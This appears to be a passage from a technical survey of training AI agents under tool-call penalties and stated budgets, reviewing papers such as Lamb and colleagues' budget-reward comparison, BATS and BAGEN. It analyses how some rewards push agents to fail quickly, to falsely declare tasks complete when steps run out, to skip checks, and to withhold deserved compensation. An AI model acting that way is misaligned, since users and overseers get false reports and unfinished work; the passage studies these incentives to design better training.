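F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Most of the improvement in question answering came from 2Wiki, where F1 rose from 45.0 to 58.6. On HotpotQA, a similar test, tool calls fell from 2.62 to 1.99 while F1 barely changed (54.1 against 54.4).

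EAPO also gives extra weight to words the model was unsure about when its answer was right, and to words it was confident about when its answer was wrong, so its higher scores are not due to the penalty alone. On HotpotQA, removing the penalty raised calls to 3.49 and lowered F1 to 51.2. Removing the extra weighting instead lowered calls to 1.48 and F1 to 51.4.

The agent did not learn when to avoid using tools on math problems. It made 1.01 calls per question on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, and scored 92.0%, although the original model had scored 90.2% without tools. The agent may have failed to learn this because the training runs without tools included an instruction not to use them, so what it learned from those runs may not carry over to prompts without that instruction. Chen and colleagues note that existing tests consist mostly of hard problems and are poorly suited to finding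 needless calls. They scored answers and counted calls and tokens, but did not examine checks or early stops separately.

### Charging only for waste

Another approach leaves useful calls free and charges only for the rest. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, trained an 8B agent that answers questions about images by zooming in, searching for similar images or searching for text. Before the main training, a stronger model studied the agent's practice runs and wrote down the necessary steps for each question, each with a goal, a tool and a piece of information to find. The agent never sees this list, but a judge model uses it to score the calls:

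- +0.3 for the first call that pursues a necessary goal
- +0.7 for extracting the information that the goal requires
- −0.3 for a call that matches no outstanding goal
- −0.1 for each further call at the same goal.

The software divides the total by the number of necessary steps, halves the result, and adds it to the rewards for a correct answer and valid formatting.

Under this scheme, an agent can still benefit from persisting. If a search has failed to find the required information, another attempt loses 0.1 and gains 0.7 if it works, so it is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds one in seven. After the agent has found everything on the list, however, any further call loses at least 0.1 before scaling. The researchers prove that the best policy is then to answer at once, assuming that later calls cannot make the answer more likely to be correct. That assumption excludes the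 value of verification. If a search result is wrong, a second source could reveal the error, but the scheme would penalize the search for one as a repeat.

In the paper's example, two agents were asked when the game *Stray* came out on the Nintendo Switch. The agent trained without the penalty for repeats found the date on its first search and then ran eight more. The agent trained with the full scheme stopped after one search, and both answered correctly. The eight extra searches were wasteful, but one extra search might have been a reasonable check.

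Across seven tests, the full scheme averaged 69.7% accuracy with 1.55 calls per question, while training on correct answers and formatting alone gave 69.6% with 3.11 calls. The second agent was trained on fewer questions, so the comparison isn't exact. The remaining calls were useful, since giving the trained agent its tools on a matched set of 2,317 questions corrected 508 wrong answers and made only 115 right answers wrong.

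Long and colleagues also had a judge model examine every call in 300 runs from each agent. Adding the penalty for repeated calls cut redundant calls from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls. The share of runs in which every call was necessary and the answer correct rose from 29.3% to 58.7%. A blinded human check of 100 judgements agreed with the judge model in 97% of cases. This audit is much better evidence about waste than a count of calls, but it covers only calls the agent made. It can't detect searches the agent should have made but didn't, so it doesn't measure early stopping.

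### A free allowance

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, tackled the opposite temptation. They reward an agent for covering the steps of a reference solution, which encourages it to make extra calls in the hope of matching more steps. Their penalty begins only after a free allowance, B, which grows with the task:

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B, with B = n + 0.5 × n, rounded up,

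where n is the number of calls in the reference solution. A four-call task has an allowance of six. An agent that makes eight calls loses 0.167, which the total reward weights at 0.15, for a final loss of 0.025. Missing one of the four reference steps costs 0.125 in the coverage score, five times as much. Stopping early saves nothing, because the penalty is already zero within the allowance.

The allowance also gives checks some protection. Suppose a reference repair of auth.ts takes four calls and leaves out the second test run. An agent that adds that test run makes five calls, which is still fewer than six, so it incurs no efficiency penalty. But another part of the reward, which adds up to 0.2 in proportion to the share of calls whose tools also appear in the reference solution, can undo this. If the check needs a tool that the reference never used, only four of the five calls match and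 the agent loses 0.04, more than the efficiency penalty for making eight calls.

The researchers trained four models of 4B to 8B on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Actions in these services have lasting effects, so the tasks resemble an agent's ordinary work more than looking up facts does. All four models improved on all three benchmarks, although one gain was only 0.1 points. To test the allowance, the researchers retrained the 4B model with variants of the penalty:

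| Efficiency penalty | BFCL, calls over several turns | τ²-bench, customer service | T-Eval, tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| With free allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No allowance (B = n) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

Without the allowance, the penalty gave worse results than no penalty on two of the three tests. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain this. When every run in a group covers the same steps, a penalty on the first extra call determines their ranking, while an allowance leaves them tied. The evidence is weak, however, because replacing the language model that writes the training conversations lowered the 4B model's BFCL score by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points lost by removing the allowance.

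Training also included 1,122 requests that needed no tools, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise, and 1,500 conversations in which it lacked a needed tool and had to ask for clarification. These give the agent practice in stopping for a good reason, which the question-answering experiments mostly leave out. On τ²-bench, an early stop or a false claim of completion would normally count as a failed task, but the score doesn't separate these from other failures. T-Eval has a separate score for review, which rose for three of the four models. It measures skill at reviewing, so it doesn't show how often the agents check their own work. The paper gives no call counts before and after training, so it doesn't show how much the penalty reduced tool use.

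### Collapse without a price

Tool calls can almost disappear even when training doesn't explicitly penalize them. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), an agent with visual tools began training at about 0.63 calls per question and settled at 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. The paper describes the penalty on needless calls as only implicit and interprets the decline as efficiency. That may be right if the tools rarely helped, but the call count alone doesn't show whether the agent learned to call tools only when they help or nearly stopped calling them even when they would.

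Training settings can cause failures too. Abdelaziz and colleagues found that two of their model families became much worse at multi-turn tasks at a learning rate of 0.000001. A third model, Qwen3-8B, diverged at that rate and became stable only at a rate 20 times lower. The efficiency penalty was the same in all these runs, so a developer who saw only the failed runs might have blamed the penalty for a problem that a smaller learning rate solved.

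Rewarding tool use can also cause a collapse, in which the number of calls rises. Long and colleagues trained one variant with a reward for pursuing the right goals, but no reward for extracting the information and no penalty for repeats. After about 100 steps, its reward for correct answers collapsed while its reward for tool use kept climbing. It ended with 5.36 calls per question and an average accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 1.55 calls and 69.7% for the full scheme.

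Formatting errors can look even more like call collapse. The software running the agent recognises a tool call by its structure, often by special markers at the beginning and end. If training damages the agent's ability to write those markers, the software may miss a call the agent tried to make. In frameworks that end the run when a reply has no tool call, the failed attempt then appears in the record as a decision to stop. The deadlock in *CIGPO*, mentioned in the theory section, also began with malformed outputs.

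Chen and colleagues try to prevent such errors by giving badly formatted runs a reward of −1. As written, however, their formula multiplies that −1 by the same factor as any other reward, which shrinks the penalty to −0.17 on an easy question with three extra calls. Applying the factor only to correct answers would avoid this. A developer can also count rejected tool requests separately from calls, to avoid mistaking formatting failures for economical tool use.

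## Training experiments: budgets the agent is told

A fixed penalty per tool call teaches an agent to limit its calls to the same degree on every later task. A developer can instead state a budget at the start of each run and vary it during training, so that the same agent learns to finish quickly when the budget is small and work longer when it is large. Aggarwal and Welleck did this for single answers by stating a length in the prompt. The problem is harder for an agent, which must spread one budget over many turns before it knows what its tools will return.

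### One agent, many budgets

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, compared ten ways of rewarding an agent for keeping to a stated budget. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent runs errands for a user by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, such as music and payment services. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid to carry out instructions such as opening two doors, and it sees only a small area of the grid at a time.

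The budgets limited steps, calls to the apps or generated tokens in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. Each agent trained in one environment with one kind of budget, set at six different amounts. For the 9B model in AppWorld, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. For each task, the software picked one of the six amounts at random, stated it in the prompt, and reported how much was left after every turn. The agent then attempted the task eight times with that budget, and training compared those eight runs only with one another. The researchers used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

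For comparison, they also trained an agent that saw the same budget messages but earned 1 for success and 0 for failure, however much it spent. They set the six AppWorld budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of this agent's spending, so most of the budgets are tight. About three quarters of its ordinary runs would exceed the third budget. Its spending hardly changed with the stated budget, so the choice of budgets partly explains why it often exceeded them. Anthropic, by contrast, advises developers to start with a budget at the 99th percentile.

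### Compliance without work

The paper scores each agent at each budget on within-budget success and compliance. Within-budget success counts only tasks solved without exceeding the budget. Compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget without being cut off, whether or not they succeed. An agent that quits on its first turn complies with every budget in the study, so high compliance is a good result only if within-budget success is also high.

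Subtracting within-budget success from compliance gives the share of runs that ended on time but failed. In AppWorld, the agent ends a run by calling a function named complete_task, and its instructions give it no separate way to report unfinished work. The software also stops runs at 40 or 50 turns, but the step budgets are all smaller than that. Every failure within a step budget therefore ends with the agent wrongly reporting that the task is complete, a point the paper doesn't pursue. In some of these runs the agent probably missed an error, and in others it may have declared the task complete because its steps were running out. The paper doesn't count the two kinds separately.

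BabyAI provides no evidence about quitting because the agent has no quit action. Each run continues until the agent completes its mission or reaches the 50-turn limit.

### What each reward pays

In the table, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is the amount spent divided by the stated budget, and x is the overspend as a share of the budget (0 if there is none). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. Λ is a penalty weight for overspending that the training software adjusts. The last four columns show the reward for a success at 80% of the budget, a failure at 10%, a failure at 90% and a success at 120%.

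| Reward | Formula | Success at 80% | Failure at 10% | Failure at 90% | Success at 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with a cutoff at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | cut off |
| Gate | R within budget, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.60 | −0.14 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
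| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Linear-Mag | R − min(x, 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Rate | R within budget, otherwise R − Λ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Dual | R within budget, otherwise R − min(x, 1)/2 − Λ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.90 |

Linear-Mag adapts the graded length penalty from *DAPO* so that the penalty starts at the stated budget and reaches its maximum at twice the budget.

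Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalize resource use within the budget, so only they score a quick failure above a slower one that stays within it. Under Gate-Neg, Sigmoid-Gate, Linear-Mag, Rate and Dual, speed within the budget doesn't affect the score, but a failure scores lower once it exceeds the budget (for Rate, if Λ is above zero). Under Gate and Exp-Mag, every failure scores zero, so giving up never scores better than trying.

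Linear-Cost converts the stated budget into a penalty per call. With a budget of B calls, each call subtracts 1/(2B) from the reward, so a budget of ten calls gives a penalty of 0.05 per call. That is the break-even penalty for the hard task in the theory section, where ten calls raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60. The ten calls fit within the budget, but the agent's average reward is 0.10 whether it makes them or guesses at once. Under Gate, the average reward is 0.60 for making the calls and 0.10 for guessing.

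The same contrast applies to checking finished work. In the theory section's example, a two-call check raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95. Under Linear-Cost, an agent with a stated budget below 20 calls does better to skip the check, even if it has calls to spare. Under the eight rewards that don't penalize calls within the budget, the check is worthwhile whenever it fits, because unused calls add no reward. But these rewards don't discourage waste. An agent told that it may take 36 steps still gets the full reward if it takes all 36 to finish a job that needs five. The paper doesn't count checks, so it is unknown whether agents trained with these eight rewards check more.

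Linear-Cost encourages quick failure even under Dr. GRPO. Suppose four runs fail at 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% of the budget. Their advantages are 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15, so the quickest failure has half the advantage of a success in a group split evenly between successes and failures. The training software may strengthen this effect, because it discards some material with negative advantages to keep such material to at most a quarter of each batch. The quickest failure has a positive advantage, so it keeps its full weight.

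Gate-Neg creates a different incentive to stop early when the agent is close to the limit. Suppose an agent is nearly out of tokens, and its next action would finish the task on time with probability 0.3 but overrun the budget with probability 0.4. Under Gate-Neg, the action earns −0.1 on average, while falsely declaring the task complete earns 0. Under Gate, the action earns 0.3 on average and the false declaration still earns 0. Gate-Neg also gives a late success a lower reward than an on-time failure. Rate and Dual avoid this by limiting Λ.

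### Results for the ten rewards

Without further training, the models did badly even though they saw the budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the 9B model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the 4B model solved 19%. Training on success alone improved these results. The better budget rewards further improved both within-budget success and compliance, although not every reward beat training on success alone in every setting.

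To rank the ten rewards, Lamb and colleagues found the best within-budget success at each budget and measured how far each reward fell short of it. They call the average shortfall "regret". They also counted how often each reward came within two points of the best. Both figures cover eight settings (four kinds of budget and two model sizes).

| Reward | Mean regret, in points | Within two points of the best |
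|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% |

The order of the top five means little. Most comparisons rest on a single training run for each reward and setting. When the researchers repeated training with two more random seeds for two of the rewards, the three Linear-Mag agents differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets and the Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few. Noise also inflates regret, since the best of ten measurements is usually a lucky one. If all ten rewards were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of two points, each reward would still show a mean regret of about three points. On AppWorld, each measurement covers 672 runs,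 with a standard error of just under two points at a success rate of 50%. (The true noise between rewards is somewhat smaller, because every agent faces the same tasks, but differences between training runs add to it.)

Gate's lead over Trunc is one of the larger, more informative gaps. It suggests that letting a run continue past the budget and giving it no reward teaches the agent more than cutting the run off. Under Gate, if another run in the group succeeds on time, training discourages everything the late run did, including its actions after the limit. Under Trunc, those actions never happen, so the agent gets no practice in recognising that it has gone too far. Trunc is faster, though, because the software doesn't have to generate the extra steps.

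Gate-Neg generally gave the highest compliance, so a developer who looked only at compliance would have chosen it, but its regret was almost twice Gate's. The researchers suggest that its heavy penalty makes the agent hesitant near the limit, as expected from the arithmetic above. This is the study's clearest sign that a reward for obeying the budget reduced the amount of work done.

Linear-Cost did better than its formula suggests. The formula makes quick failure attractive, yet Linear-Cost's regret was close to Gate's. This may be partly because many of the budgets were tight, so an agent that finished early was more likely to finish on time. The agent may also have abandoned tasks it would have failed anyway. Regret averages over easy and hard tasks, so it can't be used to separate these explanations. The result shows that a penalty that starts with the first action doesn't necessarily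 ruin an agent, at least when the penalty is scaled to a stated budget and the training doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

AppWorld labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and the 9B agents trained with budget rewards spent more on the harder ones. With step and token budgets, they also generally spent more when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that had learned to give up on hard tasks would spend less on them. But the paper doesn't give success rates by difficulty, and an agent can spend a lot on a hard task and still end it with a false declaration.

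### Saving steps by doing more at once

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual also learned to put several calls into one step. The prompt for step budgets recommends this because a block of code counts as one step however many calls it makes. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, while these agents made about 1.9 with a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The averages cover only runs that ended within budget, but they show these agents using fewer steps without making fewer calls.

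However, an agent that batches its actions doesn't see the result of one before it takes the next, and under a step limit, stopping to look uses up another step. In BabyAI, an agent can send a list of moves as a single turn, but it sees nothing until the list ends, and one invalid move cancels the entire list and still uses up the turn. In one successful run with a budget of seven turns, the 9B agent planned its route, sent a seven-move trip to the second door as one block, and finished in four turns. In an AppWorld training run with two steps left, the agent decided to combine several delete calls in one block. That was efficient, but deletions are also where a person would most want the agent to check the first result before going on.

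The prompts both encourage and discourage checking. The general AppWorld instructions tell the agent to make sure that everything works before any irreversible change, and to verify every part of the task before finishing. The text for call budgets adds "don't make a call just in case", but many useful checks could be described that way. The researchers didn't train agents without this advice, so the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the rewards.

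### A price for each budget

Rate and Dual use multipliers, as described in the section on constraints, but with a separate one for each budget. With a single limit across all budgets, the agent could overspend often on tight budgets and make up for it by rarely overspending on generous ones, much as an agent can meet a minimum overall success rate while abandoning the hard tasks. Lamb and colleagues therefore require that no more than 5% of runs overspend at each budget. After each batch of runs, the software adjusts the multiplier for every budget that appeared in the batch, keeping it between zero and a cap. For the 9B model, the adjustment is 0.06 times the gap between the measured overspend rate and 5%.

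The overspending penalty is capped at 1 for Rate and at 0.5 for Dual, which has a second penalty of up to 0.5. A success that overspends therefore never scores below a failure that stays within budget. The cap also keeps the penalty from rising forever when the budget is too small for the task. However, it removes the guarantee that the agent will overspend in at most 5% of runs, because the penalty can't rise any further once it reaches the cap.

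Dual's price rises much faster than it falls. If 65% of the runs at a given budget overspend, each update raises the price by 0.036, and it reaches its cap in 14 updates. If the agent then stops overspending altogether, each update lowers the price by only 0.003, so it would take about 167 updates to return to zero. Training the 9B model took 120 updates, so a price driven up by overspending early in training can stay above zero until training ends.

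The measurements behind these updates are also noisy. Each batch for the 9B model contains eight task-budget pairs. A given budget is missing from about a quarter of the batches, and in almost half of the batches where it does appear, its overspending rate is estimated from eight runs on a single task. If one of those eight runs overspends, the measured rate is 12.5%, more than twice the target.

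Rate's weak results have a simpler explanation. Early in training, all eight runs at a tight budget may exceed it and fail. Rate then gives all eight the same penalty, and so the same reward, and the agent learns nothing from them. Dual also penalises each run by how far it exceeds the budget, which ranks the eight runs and pushes the agent towards the shortest. This again favours quicker failures, but only among runs that have already exceeded the budget. The six extra multipliers add almost no computation, since they need no additional runs or model parameters.

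### New tasks and new budgets

The researchers tested the AppWorld agents on 417 harder tasks that included apps they had not trained on. The agents trained with the better rewards still generally beat both baselines on within-budget success and compliance. The 9B agents' success also kept rising as the step budget grew past 29, the largest in training. This suggests that they had not simply learned to finish quickly, since an agent that had would gain little from extra steps.

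The AppWorld agents also worked without further training on ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. Their within-budget success rose with the budget before levelling off, and agents trained with the better rewards generally still outperformed the others. The test was easier than it may sound because the researchers adapted ASTRA to use the same Python interface as AppWorld and counted a run as a success if its similarity to a list of reference milestones reached 0.8. An agent that stopped slightly short of the goal could therefore still pass.

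At both model sizes, success generally rose with spending when the researchers counted every solved task, whether or not the agent had stayed within budget. Spending less under a tight budget therefore left more tasks unsolved, but the agents could solve some of them when told they had a larger budget. The prompts always stated a budget, so the experiments don't show how these agents behave when they aren't given one.

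No agent kept to every budget, and the researchers conclude that a strict limit still needs a cutoff. The total was fixed at the start of the run, and each agent managed only one resource. An agent with a step limit could therefore write more tokens, up to the modest cap that training placed on its reasoning. Training also ended early, since extending the Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag runs from 120 updates to 200 improved success at many budgets.

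### Learned prices in two other agents

*CLAUSE*, the graph-searching agent with a separate price for each resource, also lets the user set a budget for each question. Its three cooperating models build a small graph of relevant facts, follow paths through it, and choose which facts to pass to the language model that answers. The run ends when all three have decided to stop or any budget runs out. The user can run the same trained system with hard limits or with fixed prices.

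The model that builds the graph makes a change only if its estimated value exceeds the penalty for making it. This is the one-step version of the stopping rule, so it could reject a fact that is useful only together with another, unless the learned estimate accounts for the pair. The test questions often need such pairs. On MetaQA questions that require two connected facts, *CLAUSE* scored 39.3 percentage points higher on exact-match accuracy than GraphRAG, an existing retrieval system, with 18.6% less delay and 40.9% less graph growth. These results show that a system can stop earlier and answer better when much of what it retrieves is a distraction. They don't isolate the effect of the learned penalties, because GraphRAG differs from *CLAUSE* in many other ways.

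Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, applied a learned price to a customer-service agent at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The agent handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food, and the cost is the compensation it gives away rather than tokens or calls. Its limit is a voucher in at most 30% of conversations. A PID controller of the kind proposed by Stooke and colleagues adjusts the price, and another language model plays the customer and rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5. The paper compares four treatments of cost for a 7B model:

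| Treatment of cost | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No price | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed price | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted price, without the PID controller | 34.5% | not stated |
| Adjusted price, with the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The fixed price led the agent to give fewer vouchers than the limit allowed, and customers were the least satisfied. This is similar to stopping early, since the agent withholds an action that would have helped. But Gao and colleagues tested only one fixed price, and a lower one might have brought voucher use close to 30%. The differences in satisfaction are also small compared with the variation between repeated tests, which was about 0.1 for the final agent. An agent trained with no price could in principle copy the behaviour of the one with the PID controller, so the lower customer satisfaction without a price must come from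 how training went, or from chance.

The adjusted price didn't enforce the limit reliably either. The 7B agent gave vouchers in 30.8% of conversations with the more difficult mix of customers and in 34.6% with the easier one. A 14B agent trained the same way stayed within the limit on both, at 27.5% and 28.7%, with satisfaction of 3.05 and 3.21. The limit also applies only to the average, so the agent could meet it by refusing vouchers to customers who have good claims but are easily pacified.

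### Effort penalties in large models

Two of the rewards in the Apple and Oxford comparison come from the training of much larger models. Kimi (2026) announced K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that runs at maximum effort by default, with low and high effort settings to follow. According to Lamb and colleagues, K3's developers train a separate expert model for each effort level, using a reward that drops in a single step when a run exceeds its limit, and then train one model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts. Lamb and colleagues adapt that reward as Gate-Neg. They base Linear-Cost on the training of the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which has 552 billion parameters in its main network. By their account, that training penalises cost linearly from the first action.

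The comparison at 4B and 9B cannot show whether the step penalty or the linear penalty does more harm in the large models. It tests versions of the penalties that use budgets stated in the prompt, and model size can change the outcome. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, for example, only the 27B model stopped using tools.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that the developers penalised tool calls only in correct runs when they trained experts in tool use and search, but in all runs when they trained the expert in knowledge work. Penalising all runs gives a failed run a higher score if it makes fewer calls, as the theory section shows. Training on more runs per task reduces the damage. The knowledge-work expert made 32 runs at each task, and if each run succeeds with probability 0.10, all 32 fail only about 3% of the time, compared with 66% for a group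 of four. When at least one run succeeds, the agent has something better to imitate than a quick failure. Even 32 runs don't help much on tasks that the agent almost never solves, because with a success rate of 1%, all of them fail 72% of the time.

### From a stated budget to a success floor

Lamb and colleagues, *CLAUSE*, and Gao and colleagues all train agents to maximise success or satisfaction within a budget. None of the three requires its agents to maintain a minimum success rate while they learn to use fewer resources.

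If an agent responds to a stated budget, the developer can set a floor on its within-budget success rate after training. The developer measures that rate at several budgets on new tasks, then states the smallest budget that reaches the floor. If an agent solved 58% of tasks within budget when given 15 steps, 71% when given 22 and 78% when given 29, a floor of 75% would require 29 steps. The developer can repeat this for each class of task and give hard tasks a larger budget if needed. No multiplier has to converge, and changing the floor only requires changing the budget in the prompt.

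This works only as long as a larger budget still leads to more success, as it generally did in AppWorld. The reward also must not push the agent to save steps within its budget. Gate lets an agent with a budget of 29 steps use all 29 without penalty. With the same budget, Linear-Cost deducts about 0.017 from the reward for each step, so the agent may still stop after 12 if it expects the remaining steps to add too little.

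## Tests without training: can agents judge cost and progress?

To follow the stopping rule, an agent has to know how likely it is to be right already, how much it would gain from further work, and how many calls that work would take. It can't learn any of this from a stated budget. Several groups have tested how well language models make these judgements without special training, and a few then tried to train the skill.

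### Showing the agent what is left

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a web search tool and a page reader, with a separate allowance of calls for each. On BrowseComp, whose questions require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of questions correctly with ten calls per tool, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. Even with the largest allowance, it made only about 16 of the 200 calls allowed. The researchers explain that it stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. An agent can therefore stop early even when extra calls carry no penalty.

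Their remedy, Budget Tracker, is text in the prompt. It begins with brief advice on how to use the budget at different levels, and after every tool result it lists the calls used and the calls left. With the tracker and a limit of ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents a question. The plain agent needed a limit of 100 calls per tool and 9.9 cents a question to do as well. At the ten-call limit, the plain agent cost only 5.2 cents a question, so the tracker increased spending at the same limit. The cost per correct answer was about 50 cents for the plain agent with ten calls per tool, 53 cents with the tracker, and 79 cents for the plain agent with 100.

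With 100 calls per tool, the display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three search tests. Some of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but accuracy rose in all nine comparisons. Part of the improvement may come from the advice rather than the running count.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of work, with a single limit on all tool calls:

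| Task | Call limit | Success, plain agent | Success with Budget Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

In software repair, a larger allowance helped a lot even without the display. The plain agent averaged 46 calls under the limit of 50, so the cutoff probably ended many runs before the repair was ready. The search agent seldom reached its limit, so raising it made little difference. At the limit of 50, the display added 18.6 points at almost the same cost, 18.9 cents a task with it and 18.5 without it, perhaps because an agent that can see the cutoff coming has a chance to finish its repair in time.

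Anthropic's trial countdown of remaining tokens is a commercial control of the same kind. The company warns against budgets that are too small, but the display in these tests raised average success even at the smallest allowances. Agents could still have stopped early more often on the hardest tasks, which an average might not show.

### Checking an answer and carrying on

The same researchers built a larger system, BATS, around the display. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that suggest candidate answers and those that can test them. It keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a verification step marks each requirement in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the agent accepts the answer, continues its current approach or tries another. Finally, another model chooses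 among the accepted answers.

On BrowseComp, with 100 calls per tool, the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro came in stages:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% |
| With Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| BATS, stopping at the first answer that passes verification | 18.7% |
| BATS, continuing until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

The largest gain came from continuing after an answer had passed the agent's own verification, so a pass was a poor reason to stop. Verification still helped the version that stops at the first accepted answer. Removing it lowered that version's score from 18.7% to 15.4% on one search test and by only 1 to 1.5 points on the other two.

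On a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, that version also cost less than repeating plain runs and taking a majority vote. It reached over 37% accuracy at about 23 cents a question, while the repeated runs needed more than 50 cents.

A check adds less when it cannot gather new information. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed a completed run and revised the answer without calling any tools. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 85.9% with 28% more tokens. On HotPotQA, which requires facts from several documents, it rose only from 38.3% to 39.2% with 35% more. Full retries raised HotPotQA accuracy to 46.0% using five times the tokens, but the software stopped retrying as soon as the answer matched the official one, which a working agent would not have.

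### Estimating what a task still needs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether an agent can predict its remaining cost. They recorded complete runs, then showed the same model each run up to a given turn. The model had to give a range for the tokens still needed, or answer "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within the budget. In runs that succeeded, a range that contained the true remaining cost scored

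1 − width of the range / true remaining cost,

with a minimum of 0. A range that missed the true cost also scored 0. If 1,000 tokens remained, a range of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6, and a range of 1,100 to 1,300 would score nothing.

The tests covered Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), multi-step search, software repair, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. For all five models in all four environments, estimated ranges that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but only 30.3% of its ranges contained the true cost. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and 44.3% of its ranges contained the true cost.

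Under the stopping rule, an agent that underestimates how many more calls it needs is more likely to continue. The search agents that gave up after 16 calls probably made a different mistake, overestimating the chance that their answer was already right. An agent could make both mistakes, persisting on hopeless tasks and stopping too soon on ones it could solve.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

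### Stopping doomed runs

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the software ended each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm rate applies to each estimate, so at 6.6% per turn, an agent would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns if the errors were independent. But the reported loss in overall success is only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so the false alarms seem to cluster in a few runs.

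The savings are harder to generalise. They were largest in the warehouse and in software repair, and close to zero in search. In the warehouse, the researchers chose targets after the runs so that half the cases would fail, which left more room for savings than most ordinary work would. The calculation also relies on recorded runs, which don't show how an agent would respond to a warning. A live agent would also use extra compute to make an estimate at every turn. "Impossible" means only that the run later failed, so a new approach might still have solved the task.

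The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for Sokoban. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting a range for the cost was harder. After further reinforcement learning, 47% of the model's ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5% before any training. Wide ranges could contain the true cost more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were far from it.

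Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model either produced invalid answers or called every task impossible, so training an agent to recognise impossible tasks can make it reject solvable ones too. The skill also transferred poorly. Estimators tested on a different task earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the task they were trained on.

### Knowing when not to act

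*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests a related skill with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one version of the task in each pair and decline the other. An agent that always acts would do well on half the test and fail the rest.

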